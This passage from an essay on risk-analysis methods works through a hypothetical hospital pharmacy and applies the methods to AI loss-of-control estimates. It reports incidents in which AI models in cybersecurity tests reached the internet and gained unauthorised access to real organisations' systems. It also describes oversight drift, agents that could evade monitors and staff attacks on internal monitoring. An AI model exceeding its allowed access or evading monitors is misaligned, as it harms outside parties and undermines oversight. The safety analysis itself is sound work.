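| Step | Chance that the world is fragile, given the earlier steps | Probability of this step | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
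| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 30% |

Almost nobody who felt unsure about each step separately would give 89 per cent for the last one. It is easier to describe two or three possible worlds, estimate every step within each, and combine the totals.

The reviewers' figures show an effect of similar size. Nine of the twelve gave a number for each of the six steps. Averaging their answers to each step and then multiplying the six averages gives 5.6 per cent. Multiplying each reviewer's answers first and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2 per cent. Kokotajlo and Lifland contribute nearly three-quarters of that second average, because only people who rate every step as likely get a large product.

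That dependence on a few pessimists is one reason to distrust averages. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay for a competition on AI forecasts, Bates argues that averages mislead when the probabilities of the steps could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. He puts the best estimate of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent, and thinks it more likely than not that the true risk is below 3 per cent. In the example with two worlds, an analyst who followed this advice would report an even chance that the risk is 59 per cent and an even chance that it is 0.2 per cent. Readers should be given both figures, because the gap between them shows how much they could learn by finding out which world they are in. But someone who has to decide today how much to spend on precautions doesn't know which world she is in, so she should use the average, about 30 per cent.

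Correlation can also make a chain less likely. Carlsmith expects smaller failures before any large one, and these might lead governments to ban some systems or companies to recall them. If a trillion-dollar disaster frightened people into acting, it would lower the probability of the next step. In the hospital, the pharmacist might check the doctor's orders more carefully after finding one bad mistake. An analyst therefore has to ask whether each step makes the next more or less likely, because raising every later probability on principle would also bias the estimate.

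### The branches nobody drew

People usually allow for missing routes by adding a little at the end, as Carlsmith did with his percentage point or two. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people make this kind of allowance. They gave participants a fault tree for a car that fails to start. It had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and vandalism. A seventh covered all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged under each branch.

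People who saw the full tree put about 8 in every 100 failures to start a car under "all other problems", and another 39 under the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. A second group saw a tree without those three branches, so they should have put about 47 under "all other problems". They put 14 there and spread most of the missing failures over the branches they could see. A third group saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches, and put 23 under "all other problems" when they should have put 61. Garage mechanics were also insensitive to missing branches.

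The researchers also varied how they presented the same causes in the tree. Adding detail to the branches made little difference. But when they split one branch into two, people attributed more failures to the two combined than to the original branch.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that the error arose mainly because people judged by the causes that came to mind, and nothing reminded them of the causes on a missing branch. Ambiguity added to the error when a cause could fit under more than one branch, since people could then file a missing cause under a branch that was still there. The study had people come up with causes themselves and sort causes into categories. It also tested whether participants trusted the tree to include everything important, as they reasonably might if an expert drew it. Russo and Kolzow changed the story about where the tree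 came from and found that its credibility explained none of the error.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that when branches were missing, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't adjust enough.

These participants were dividing up failures that had already happened, while Carlsmith was estimating whether something would happen at all, so the error may differ in size in his case but is probably in the same direction. An analyst who has spent a month on six steps will find it hard to imagine a catastrophe that skips two of them, so a small allowance for other routes may reflect that difficulty more than any evidence. The hospital's analyst could ask a nurse and a former patient to list ways a wrong dose might happen before she shows them her diagram, because afterwards they will tend to think of the causes already on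 it.

Splitting a step or cause can raise or lower an estimate. Dividing a required step in two tends to lower the product, because people are reluctant to give high probabilities. When an analyst divides one of several alternative causes, people tend to give the two parts more weight together than they would give the whole. A team could therefore shift its estimate in the direction it preferred while seeming only to organize the model. To guard against this, it can settle the list of steps before anyone assigns numbers, then repeat the estimate with some steps merged.

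### Cyberattacks and loss of control

The steps in Carlsmith's argument have no past cases to count, but some other dangers from AI do. The clearest example is criminals using AI to break into computers, which SaferAI and its co-authors have modelled. Carlucci and colleagues, describing this work, say the modeller can take the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and base the probabilities on decades of reports on real attacks.

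Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals attack 1,000 hospitals a year to lock their computers and demand a ransom. They get into the network in 20 per cent of attempts. In half of those cases they gain control of an important machine, and in 40 per cent of those they finish before anyone notices. The attack succeeds 4 per cent of the time, at 40 hospitals a year. If AI helps criminals write more convincing emails and they get in 30 per cent of the time, the total rises to 60 hospitals. The modeller can compare the 40 with insurance claims now, and the 60 with next year's claims. Because she knows which step AI has changed, she can also work out how much a better email filter would help.

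The model still has the weaknesses of any chain. A hospital that lets criminals in easily may also be slow to notice them, so the steps are correlated. The catalogue lists techniques that attackers have already used, so an attack that only AI makes possible would be a missing branch. But regular records of real attacks give the modeller a good chance of finding such mistakes.

Carlucci and colleagues argue that the same method fails at every stage for loss of control. There is no agreed way to break loss of control into steps. No catastrophic case has happened, so there is no past rate to start from. Tests of whether an AI model tends to misbehave, as opposed to whether it could, are too immature to supply reliable numbers. One of the four co-authors, Jakub Kryś, works at SaferAI, so the argument doesn't come from a dislike of quantitative models. These problems are part of why they choose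 STPA and related methods, which don't need probabilities.

Carlsmith did break the problem into steps, but his reviewers' answers support Carlucci and colleagues. The reviewers' estimates of the probability that safe systems will be much harder to build ranged from 0.1 per cent to at least 80 per cent, and no records exist that could show who is closer. Such estimates are useful for finding out where people disagree, but they are statements of belief, and a regulator would be making a serious mistake to treat one like the measured failure rate of a pump.

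A record without incidents is also evidence, which slightly weakens the objection that there are no precedents. Suppose a company has used AI agents for 300 weeks without losing control of one. If the chance of losing control were the same every week and the weeks were independent, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the weekly chance was below about 1 per cent. But a weekly chance of 1 per cent adds up to about 40 per cent over a year, so nearly six years without an incident would still be weak evidence of safety. The calculation also stops applying when the company installs a more capable model, because the record covers only the old one.

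Without numbers, the company still has to decide how much to spend on oversight, and somebody's guess about the risk will influence that decision even if nobody writes it down. This is the best argument for Carlsmith's exercise, and he makes it himself when he says rough figures communicate more than a phrase like "significant risk".

The company could also measure single links in the chain, even if it can't estimate the whole chain. For example, it could plant harmful commands among an agent's actions and count how many its reviewers catch. That figure would have the same flaw as the test of the hospital's pharmacist. A system that had learned to avoid detection would choose commands that reviewers tend to miss, so reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of its commands than of the planted ones.

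## Comparing the model with the work as it is done

The hospital's analyst has built all her models from what people could tell her or what she could count, such as procedures, permissions, minutes and error rates. Then she spends a morning in the pharmacy. The pharmacist stops at an order, says the dose "looks odd", and phones the ward to ask whether the patient really weighs 75 kilograms. The nurse weighs the patient and finds that she is down to 55.

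This call appears in no procedure or diagram. According to the STPA, the pharmacist has no way to tell whether a weight is current, so the analysis somewhat overstates the danger of old weights. It also misses the danger that she will stop calling when she has more orders to check. Suppose she makes ten calls a day at four minutes each, and two of them uncover a wrong dose. (These numbers, like the hospital, are invented.) With 300 orders and 600 working minutes, the calls leave her just under 1.9 minutes an order. If the managers raise the volume to 320 orders, she can keep that pace by giving up the calls. Someone timing the checks would see no change, but two more wrong doses a day would get past her.

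### Knowing more than one can tell

If the analyst asks what looked odd, the pharmacist may have no good answer. She has *tacit knowledge*, which people use in practice but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who named the idea, gave the example in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that most people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how.

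Polanyi argues that applying any written rule takes skill that the rule doesn't contain. The hospital could write "phone the ward if the dose is unusual", but the pharmacist would still have to recognise an unusual dose. If the hospital then defined "unusual", she would have to judge whether the definition fitted the case. So an analyst can keep adding detail to a diagram without ever making it complete. Whether the missing part matters to safety will vary from case to case.

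In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins separates knowledge people could write down from knowledge they could not. Much of what experts leave unsaid is the first kind. They may be keeping it secret, assume that everyone knows it, or never have noticed that they rely on it. In the 1970s Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that none had succeeded using published papers alone, and that the successful groups had all been in contact with people who had already built one. Collins thinks the knowledge that is hardest to write down, such as how to cycle through the traffic of a particular city, belongs to a community. People pick it up by taking part, and it changes as the community does.

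The pharmacist probably has both kinds. With help, she might work out that she gets suspicious when the weight on an order exactly matches last year's. The hospital could turn that into a rule, or even software. It would be much harder to write down how she words a doubt so that a busy nurse goes and looks instead of reading the number back to her.

James Scott, a political scientist, worried more about what officials do with an incomplete picture. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he describes German foresters who counted only timber and replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did worse because the foresters had also cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. Scott also mentions the work-to-rule strike, in which workers bring an organisation almost to a halt by following its rules exactly. The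 hospital's managers could repeat the foresters' mistake. If they saw only "release" and "send back" on the analyst's diagram, they might buy software with those two buttons and move the pharmacy to a cheaper building across town.

Scott chose cases in which official schemes failed, so they show that such schemes can fail but not how often they do. Unofficial practice can also be unwise. On the same morning, the analyst might find a doctor who approves twenty drafts at once, without opening most of them, because doing so has never caused him trouble.

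### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers distinguish *work as imagined*, the procedure described in documents, from *work as done*, the procedure people carry out. Some gap between them is normal, because whoever wrote the procedure could not foresee every shortage, interruption and unusual patient. Erik Hollnagel designed FRAM to study how work gets done despite these conditions, and how it sometimes goes wrong for the same reasons.

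In FRAM, analysts divide a system into *functions*, activities such as "weigh the patient" or "check the order", rather than into components or controllers. They describe each function by up to six aspects.

| Aspect | Meaning | For "check the order" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it works on | An order that the doctor has approved |
| Output | The result | An order released or sent back |
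| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | The laboratory has reported the blood test |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The pharmacist's minutes, and a nurse who answers the phone |
| Control | What regulates it | Dosing guidelines and the hospital's rules |
| Time | Limits on when it happens or how long it takes | The hour at which the dose is due |

The model now includes the phone call, because the analyst has to ask what the pharmacist needs to check an order well. The analyst then looks for *couplings*, where the output of one function is an aspect of another. For example, the doctor's approval is the input to the check, and a nurse's free moment is one of its resources.

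Last, she asks how each output ordinarily varies and what happens when several variations coincide. Slater explains that they can amplify or dampen one another, and the "resonance" in FRAM's name refers to the cases in which they add up. Suppose the hospital's doctors prefer to approve drafts together after the morning round, so 90 of the day's 300 orders arrive between noon and one o'clock, for doses due at one. The pharmacist then has 40 seconds for each order instead of two minutes. The ward's nurses are handing over to the next shift at the same time, so nobody answers the phone. Each habit is reasonable and does little harm on its own. The analyst's earlier models hid the rush because they divided the day's minutes by the day's orders.

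### How safeguards could drift at an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues used FRAM to model their generic AI company as six functions. Four make up the daily work: a developer gives a coding agent a task, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated tests determine whether the code is accepted, and a monitoring system examines what the agent did. The other two provide computing infrastructure and set policies.

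The policy function regulates all four daily activities, which causes the gradual drift that Carlucci and colleagues describe. Over weeks and months, people grant exceptions to permissions and leave them in place. They remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. The agent produces more code, but the requirements for reviewing it stay the same. Nobody updates the agent's standing instructions after the company installs a new AI model. Each decision makes sense to the person who makes it. But people make all these decisions under the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and fatigue from false alarms, so the decisions all weaken the safeguards.

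Suppose three checks each miss 10 per cent of problems, independently. One problem in 1,000 then gets past all three. If each check drifts until it misses 20 per cent, still independently, eight in 1,000 get through. If the checks have also come to miss the same problems, as many as 200 in 1,000 get through, even though each check misses only twice as many problems as before.

The analysis produced three other patterns:

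- When the company upgrades its AI model, the agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitors still have settings that suit the old model.
- The agent's code and tests accumulate in the company's software, which reviewers and later versions of the agent then use as their standard of what is normal.
- The reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code and tends to confirm the explanation. Even a reviewer with plenty of time is open to this.

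FRAM depends on watching people work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents, so their model describes work as imagined. They acknowledge this as its main weakness. They can show that drift could happen given how the functions depend on one another, but finding out whether it is happening, or how much an agent's explanation sways reviewers, would require data over time that only the developers have. They also discarded two patterns they had considered, one because the company's baseline safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality control.

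FRAM also assumes that everyone in the system is doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to avoid the monitors would break this assumption. FRAM normally treats technology as steady and people as variable, an assumption Carlucci and colleagues had to override for an AI agent.

Something similar to the drift has since come to light in another part of the work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's checks on training environments, the tasks on which its AI models practise. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Its automated monitors flagged suspicious ones for human review, but reviewers sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms. In April the company froze all changes to these environments for about a month, during which it flagged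 problems in more than 10 per cent of those in use. The volume of work had outgrown a fixed amount of human attention, as in the drift pattern and in the pharmacy. But this case involves only one kind of check, so it doesn't confirm that several safeguards drift together.

Carlucci and colleagues suggest figures that would reveal drift, including the number and age of exceptions to permissions, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the time between an alert and someone acting on it. Because some of these figures could help an attacker, they would publish only totals and show the details to an auditor in confidence. The hospital could similarly count phone calls per hundred orders.

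### The test environment that was not isolated

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some cybersecurity tests had not run as designed, which nobody involved had known. AI companies test whether their models can break into computers by having them attack invented targets in an isolated environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the access open. In six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed, models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

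Other decisions had depended on the isolation. Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards against cyber misuse for these tests, to measure everything the models could do, and it describes this as safe only if the environment is contained. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look for its target. In August the company acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. An analyst who modelled the arrangement from its documents would have treated the environment as sealed and gone on to study what happened inside it.

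In the case of the phone call, somebody in the pharmacy knew what the diagram left out, but here neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the tests, knew that the access was open. Every engineer an analyst interviewed would sincerely have given her the wrong answer. Anthropic says that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. A good model could have prompted that check, since an analyst following STPA would ask how anyone knows that the environment is sealed, though the question is easy to think of afterwards.

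Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes another assumption that failed. The firm normally checks that the invented company in a test doesn't share its name with a real one, but in one test it missed a real, little-known domain. Even a correct check can go out of date, because people keep registering new domains. Watching the tests more closely would also have been hard, because Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of evaluations, the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and the logs are full of attacks that the models are supposed to make.

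Both companies have responded partly by checking their assumptions more often. Irregular plans to agree in writing with its customers on the assumptions behind each test and to recheck them before every run. Anthropic asks its partners to check that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "do not use the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false.

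Anthropic's first account was incomplete. In September the company reported a fourth incident, from January. Its first search had missed the transcripts, and it came across them while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. It said it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on its statements. It still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

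These are the companies' own accounts. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, but as of late November 2026 its list of publications did not include a report on them.

### When a hunch is worth trusting

The objection from tacit knowledge matters less if the pharmacist's hunches are no better than chance. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied how intuition fails, and Gary Klein, who studied experts whose intuition works, examined when such hunches can be trusted. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they conclude that the answer depends on whether the environment is predictable enough to learn from and whether the person has had a proper chance to learn it. How confident the person feels is not a reliable guide to whether a hunch is right.

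Klein's best-known subjects were fire commanders, who have no time to compare options. They usually thought of only one course of action, though he and his colleagues had expected them to weigh up two. They recognised the type of fire from more than a decade of experience, imagined carrying out the obvious response, and adjusted or replaced it if they foresaw a problem. They could often tell that a house was about to collapse.

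Kahneman's early experience was the opposite. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and came away from each interview with a strong sense of knowing the person. Statistics from the training school later showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet his sense of conviction did not fade. (In many tasks of this sort, a simple statistical rule beats the expert.)

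Fires follow physical laws, and a fire commander soon sees whether he was right, whereas an interviewer gets weak cues and learns the result much later, if at all. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that predictability and feedback are connected, because experience can give accurate feedback only when the task is predictable. This makes the stock market hard to learn from, since, as *Expertise* explains, prices should already reflect any public information about where they are heading.

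The pharmacist sees the same drugs and the same wards every day, and when she phones about a dose she finds out within minutes whether she was right. But if she releases a wrong dose without phoning, she may never hear about it. She therefore knows how many of her ten calls were unnecessary, but has little idea how many of the other 290 orders deserved one. Her experience may also have become less useful when the software assistant arrived, because she learned to recognise the mistakes of hurried doctors, and the assistant's mistakes appear in complete, tidy drafts.

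Kahneman and Klein were not writing about AI, but their two conditions can be applied to it.

| Work in AI safety | Are there regular patterns to learn? | How good is the feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to break a safeguard | Yes, for a given system | Immediate, since the attempt works or it doesn't |
| Reviewing code written by an agent | Yes, until the company changes its AI model | Quick for a bug that fails a test, possibly none for a hidden flaw |
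| Sorting a monitor's alerts | Partly | Poor, unless someone rechecks the dismissed ones |
| Estimating the chance that humanity loses control of AI | Nobody knows | None |

People who test safeguards are in the best position to check their hunches about where a system is weak, because they get clear results many times a day. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, and that a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research, also found new ones.

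People who sort alerts get practice but little feedback on whether they judged correctly. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderately serious alerts over five months, or six or seven a day. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses one usually hears nothing more, and may grow more confident with each mistake. Anthropic has said it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misbehaviour by its models. A company could give reviewers more feedback by having a second person re-examine a random sample of dismissed alerts and tell the first reviewer what they found.

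Nobody has had a chance to learn what comes before a catastrophic loss of control, so even long experience in the field is no reason to trust a strong feeling about how likely one is. An analyst also has little reason to trust her feeling that her diagram is complete, because she can't learn what she left out by drawing it.

### Finding out what people know

Knowledge that seems impossible to describe can sometimes be written down. Kahneman and Klein recount a study of nurses in an intensive care unit for newborn babies, who could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. The nurses couldn't say how they did it. The researchers then asked them about particular babies, one incident at a time, and compiled a list of signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed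 the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

The hospital's analyst could use this kind of *critical-incident interview* by asking the pharmacist to go through her last three calls in detail, including what was on the screen, what she looked at first and what she expected the nurse to say. This works better than asking for general principles because people are poor at explaining their own decisions. But it depends on memory, so it favours dramatic cases over routine ones, and it misses any mistake she never learned about.

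Observation picks up routine things that people would not think to mention, as it did with the phone call. It is slow and easily misses rare events. If something happens on one shift in 50, an analyst who watches five shifts has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it (1 − 0.98⁵). People may also behave better when someone is watching. With AI agents, an analyst can read complete logs instead, but a search through so many logs can easily miss something, as Anthropic's did. A model's written reasons are also no more dependable than a person's.

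She can also trace one real order through the diagram with the people who do the work, asking them to point to where it goes next. They will quickly notice a wrong arrow but are less likely to notice a missing one, for the same reason that garage mechanics overlooked the missing branches of a fault tree. If managers are present, the workers may also describe the official procedure instead of what they actually do. The analyst should therefore observe and interview people before showing them the diagram.

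None of these methods reveals things that nobody knows about, such as an open internet connection. The analyst has to test the system to find such things, by trying to connect from inside the sealed environment or by entering an old weight for an invented patient and tracking what happens to the order.

Some of what the pharmacist knows will stay unwritten, but the model can still record where she uses it. The analyst can add "phone the ward about a doubtful dose" as a function and list four minutes and an available nurse as its resources, without describing what makes a dose look odd. The managers can then see what they would lose by adding another 20 orders. They should probably not set a target of ten calls a day, because the pharmacist would make some calls about normal-looking doses just to meet it.

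## What analytic detachment costs the analyst

After her morning in the pharmacy, the hospital's analyst records the phone call as four minutes spent and one wrong dose prevented. The patient whose weight had dropped from 75 to 55 kilograms becomes part of a percentage. The analyst can't avoid this, because nobody can add up patients' stories, but after months of it she might care less about the patients or stop noticing when a result feels wrong. Or she might take a frightening result to heart and suffer for it.

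### Sympathy for people who appear as numbers

The best-known evidence that analysis makes people less caring comes from experiments on charitable giving. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus five one-dollar bills to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave each person an envelope and a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics.

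| Letter | Average gift without the lesson | Average gift after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson halved the gifts to Rokia and barely changed gifts to the people in the statistics. Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, people gave an average of $2.38 after reading Rokia's story alone, but $1.43 when the letter also included the statistics. In the other, people who had just done some arithmetic gave Rokia $1.19, compared with $2.34 from people who had just answered questions about their feelings.

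The lesson affected people's donations more clearly than their sympathy. Small and colleagues also asked people in the first experiment how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt, and the lesson made no significant difference to their answers. People may have felt just as much for Rokia but relied on the feeling less when they decided what to give.

In a 2010 field study, Friedrich and McGuire reported that people who described their usual thinking as less analytical gave more to a single identified victim than to statistical victims, while more analytical people did not.

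Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman then repeated two of the original experiments with about a thousand people, after registering their plan. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists this 2024 study as the only attempt and records it as failed. In the first original experiment, reading about Rokia rather than the statistics accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in gifts. In the replication it accounted for none, with a 95 per cent interval that reached only 0.3 per cent, so there may be no extra giving to Rokia for a lesson to reduce.

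The replication used imaginary donations, and people may treat imaginary money differently from real cash. Maier and his co-authors acknowledged this and called for a repeat with real money. They also reanalysed earlier studies and suspected that journals had favoured positive results. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that the statistical method used in the reanalysis can pull estimates of real effects towards zero. This objection weakens the reanalysis but does not affect the replication.

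Related studies suggest that thinking may make people more even-handed without making them colder. Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking, good and bad?*, asked 245 Israeli students how much of a possible 100-shekel prize they would give to children with cancer. Students who simply decided offered 65 shekels for one child and 39 for a group of eight. Students told to think carefully offered 47 for the one and 52 for the eight. Moche and colleagues conclude that deliberation reduced the overall willingness to help, but in this sample the average of the two offers fell only from 52 to 49. (The increase for the group could be chance.)

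A philosophical argument can raise donations. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020), Americans who saw no appeal pledged an average of $36 from a possible $100 prize. Those who read an argument for helping distant strangers pledged $42, and those who saw a photograph and story of a child in need pledged $46. The argument's effect was barely statistically significant, but the two appeals did not differ significantly, and adding the argument to the photograph did not reduce pledges.

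The largest direct test of the claim that analysis makes people callous failed to replicate the effect, so the claim is weak support for any decision about how analysts should work. The experiments also concern strangers deciding on a small gift within minutes, whereas an analyst may spend months on a model. Across eight studies, Patil, Cikara and Cushman (2021) found that people who reason well are more willing to accept harm to one person for the sake of several, but that their concern about the harm is unrelated to how well they reason. This is some evidence against the idea that analytical people are cold, though it doesn't show how doing analysis affects people over time.

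### What nuclear strategists could say

Carol Cohn describes in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987) how this happened to her over a year. In 1984 she attended a two-week summer workshop on nuclear strategy, then stayed on at the university centre that studied it. She had expected cold-blooded people, but found many of the strategists charming, funny and decent. They called the destruction of cities "countervalue attacks" and dead civilians "collateral damage".

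Cohn learned the defense analysts' vocabulary so that she could talk to them. The acronyms were quick and fun to say, and mastering them made her feel that nuclear weapons were under control. The more she talked with the analysts, the less nuclear war frightened her. She could discuss the weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn.

She also tried asking well-informed questions in ordinary English, and the strategists treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she used their terms, she got long, serious answers but couldn't express her own concerns. The nearest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance of weapons. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like an activist rather than an expert.

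Cohn's most telling example is a published argument about two countries armed with single-warhead missiles, where destroying one enemy missile in its silo takes two warheads. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles. If one side fires them all, it destroys 500 of the other's, leaving the other side with 500 and itself with none. By this argument, the attacker "ends up worse off", although a thousand nuclear bombs have just exploded in the victim's country. This makes sense only if gains and losses are counted in missiles. Cohn doubted that more vivid words would help much, because the model itself left people out.

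Her account comes from one observer at one centre. People get used to most frightening subjects, so she could not tell how much of her loss of fear came from the language and how much from familiarity. Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited*, calls the paper influential and describes how it shaped her own career, but this doesn't show whether the paper's account is right. The missile argument is better evidence, since any reader can check what is being counted.

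The hospital's model has a similar fault if it only counts wrong doses. Suppose that, in the same hour, the pharmacist can catch either ten wrong doses of a vitamin or two of a heart drug. (These numbers are invented, like the hospital's others.) Catching the vitamin errors improves the hospital's figures more, but catching the other two could save a life. An analyst who had spent the morning with patients would probably notice this, while one who had worked only with the totals might not. An analyst can correct the fault by weighting each error by the harm it would do, which is more useful than describing errors in more emotional language. Likewise, an AI company whose list of losses includes only revenue and reputation needs to add loss of life.

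### Losing a useful hunch

Analysis may also damage a sound judgement. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked from the best to nearly the worst. Some students wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating it. Students who gave no reasons agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55, compared with only 0.11 for those who analysed their reasons. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for choosing university courses were less likely to pick the ones that earlier students had rated highly.

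Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their opinion to fit. It is easier to write that a jam is lumpy than to describe what makes it taste good. But students may not enjoy the jams that experts rank highest, and 49 people are a small sample. Basketball gives a clearer standard because predictions can be checked against the results of games. Halberstadt and Levine reported in 1999 that fans who analysed their reasons predicted results less accurately than fans who did not.

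Tests of related ideas have had mixed results. In 2014 a large group of laboratories confirmed Schooler's earlier finding that witnesses who describe a robber's face can become worse at recognising him, although the size of the effect depended on the timing. In 2015 Nieuwenstein and colleagues found no support for the popular claim that people make complicated choices better after a distraction than after thinking. None of these studies repeated the jam experiment. It is plausible that giving reasons can distort a judgement, especially about things that are hard to describe, but the evidence doesn't justify avoiding analysis.

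Suppose the hospital made the pharmacist type a reason before she phoned a ward about a dose. She might then phone only when she could say what was wrong, such as a dose above the printed limit, and release doses that merely looked odd. The hospital could avoid this by letting her phone first and write the reason afterwards.

An analyst's hunch deserves some attention too. Ben Garfinkel found the product of his answers to Carlsmith's six steps surprisingly low, and Eli Lifland's overall forecast for superhuman coders was later than his model's. Both had good reason to look for a mistake, but neither had reason to replace the model's result with his hunch, because nobody gets the feedback that would make hunches about such events reliable.

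### When the gut lags behind the model

Joseph Carlsmith had the opposite trouble. He felt calm about a danger that he believed was real. In 2023 he wrote that he had accepted the argument for AI risk for years without being able to picture the danger. He imagined burning cities when he thought of nuclear war, but he had no such image for AI. At Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he once asked a colleague how he should imagine AI killing everyone, and the colleague answered, "whirling knives".

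For a while he treated his lack of fear as a sign that the argument might be weaker than it looked. Then he tried one of the new language models and felt as if he had received surprising news, even though he had expected AI to improve quickly. He concluded that his gut feelings had not reflected what he already knew.

He also came to doubt his 2021 estimate. It gave a 65 per cent chance that people would build the dangerous kind of system and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Dividing the second figure by the first implied that, if such systems existed, he would put the chance of catastrophe at about 8 per cent. When he imagined facing real machines that could outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more worried than that.

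A rule of probability can expose this kind of inconsistency. Let *p* be the probability that someone now gives to a catastrophe. She is about to learn whether the next AI model is alarmingly capable. If her beliefs are consistent, then

*p* = P(alarming) × P(catastrophe given alarming) + P(not alarming) × P(catastrophe given not alarming).

The right-hand side is the average of her possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. So her expected future probability must equal her present one. In an example of Carlsmith's, she thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the new model will be alarming. She would then put catastrophe at 50 per cent, and otherwise at 10 per cent:

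0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

She can therefore expect to become more worried four times out of five without being inconsistent, because the likely rise, from 42 to 50 per cent, is a quarter the size of the unlikely fall, from 42 to 10 per cent.

The same average limits how often her probability can rise a lot. Let *q* be the chance that it will at least double. In those cases it will be at least 2*p*, and in all others it can't be below zero, so

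*p* ≥ *q* × 2*p* + (1 − *q*) × 0, which means that *q* ≤ 1/2.

In the same way, the chance that her probability will rise at least tenfold can't be more than one in ten.

Now suppose her gut feelings don't affect her estimate, because the new model still seems remote. She guesses that an alarming model would raise her probability of catastrophe only to 20 per cent, which makes her present figure 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 18 per cent. But if she met such a model, she would be frightened and say 50 per cent. She therefore has an 80 per cent chance of going from 18 to 50, when the rule allows at most 18/50, or 36 per cent. She needs to change something now, or decide in advance to distrust her later fear.

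The rule doesn't settle whether to trust your present estimate or your later one. Someone with a phobia of flying knows she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now because of that. On AI, Carlsmith usually trusts his later self, who will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement call. He also thinks he should take his later self equally seriously if that self turns out to be calmer.

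The lower an estimate is, the less room it leaves for a later rise. David Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002 per cent allows at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1 per cent. This is a problem for anyone who shares his figure but can easily imagine being at 1 per cent after the next impressive release, though not for someone who is sure that no such release would move her. The rule also assumes that people have worked through the consequences of what they already believe, so a person who discovers a flaw in her own reasoning may have to move much further. Carlsmith thinks she should then say "oops" rather than defend the old number.

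### The strain of believing it

Bringing feelings into line with a grim estimate can hurt. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* describes how this happened to a student who had read Carlsmith's essay. About six months before writing it, he had accepted on a gut level both that he would die one day and what he already believed about AI. He became depressed, lost much of his motivation to work and thought less clearly. He put off exams and did a poor job of running his university's group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. His wish to help others also gave way to concern for his own survival.

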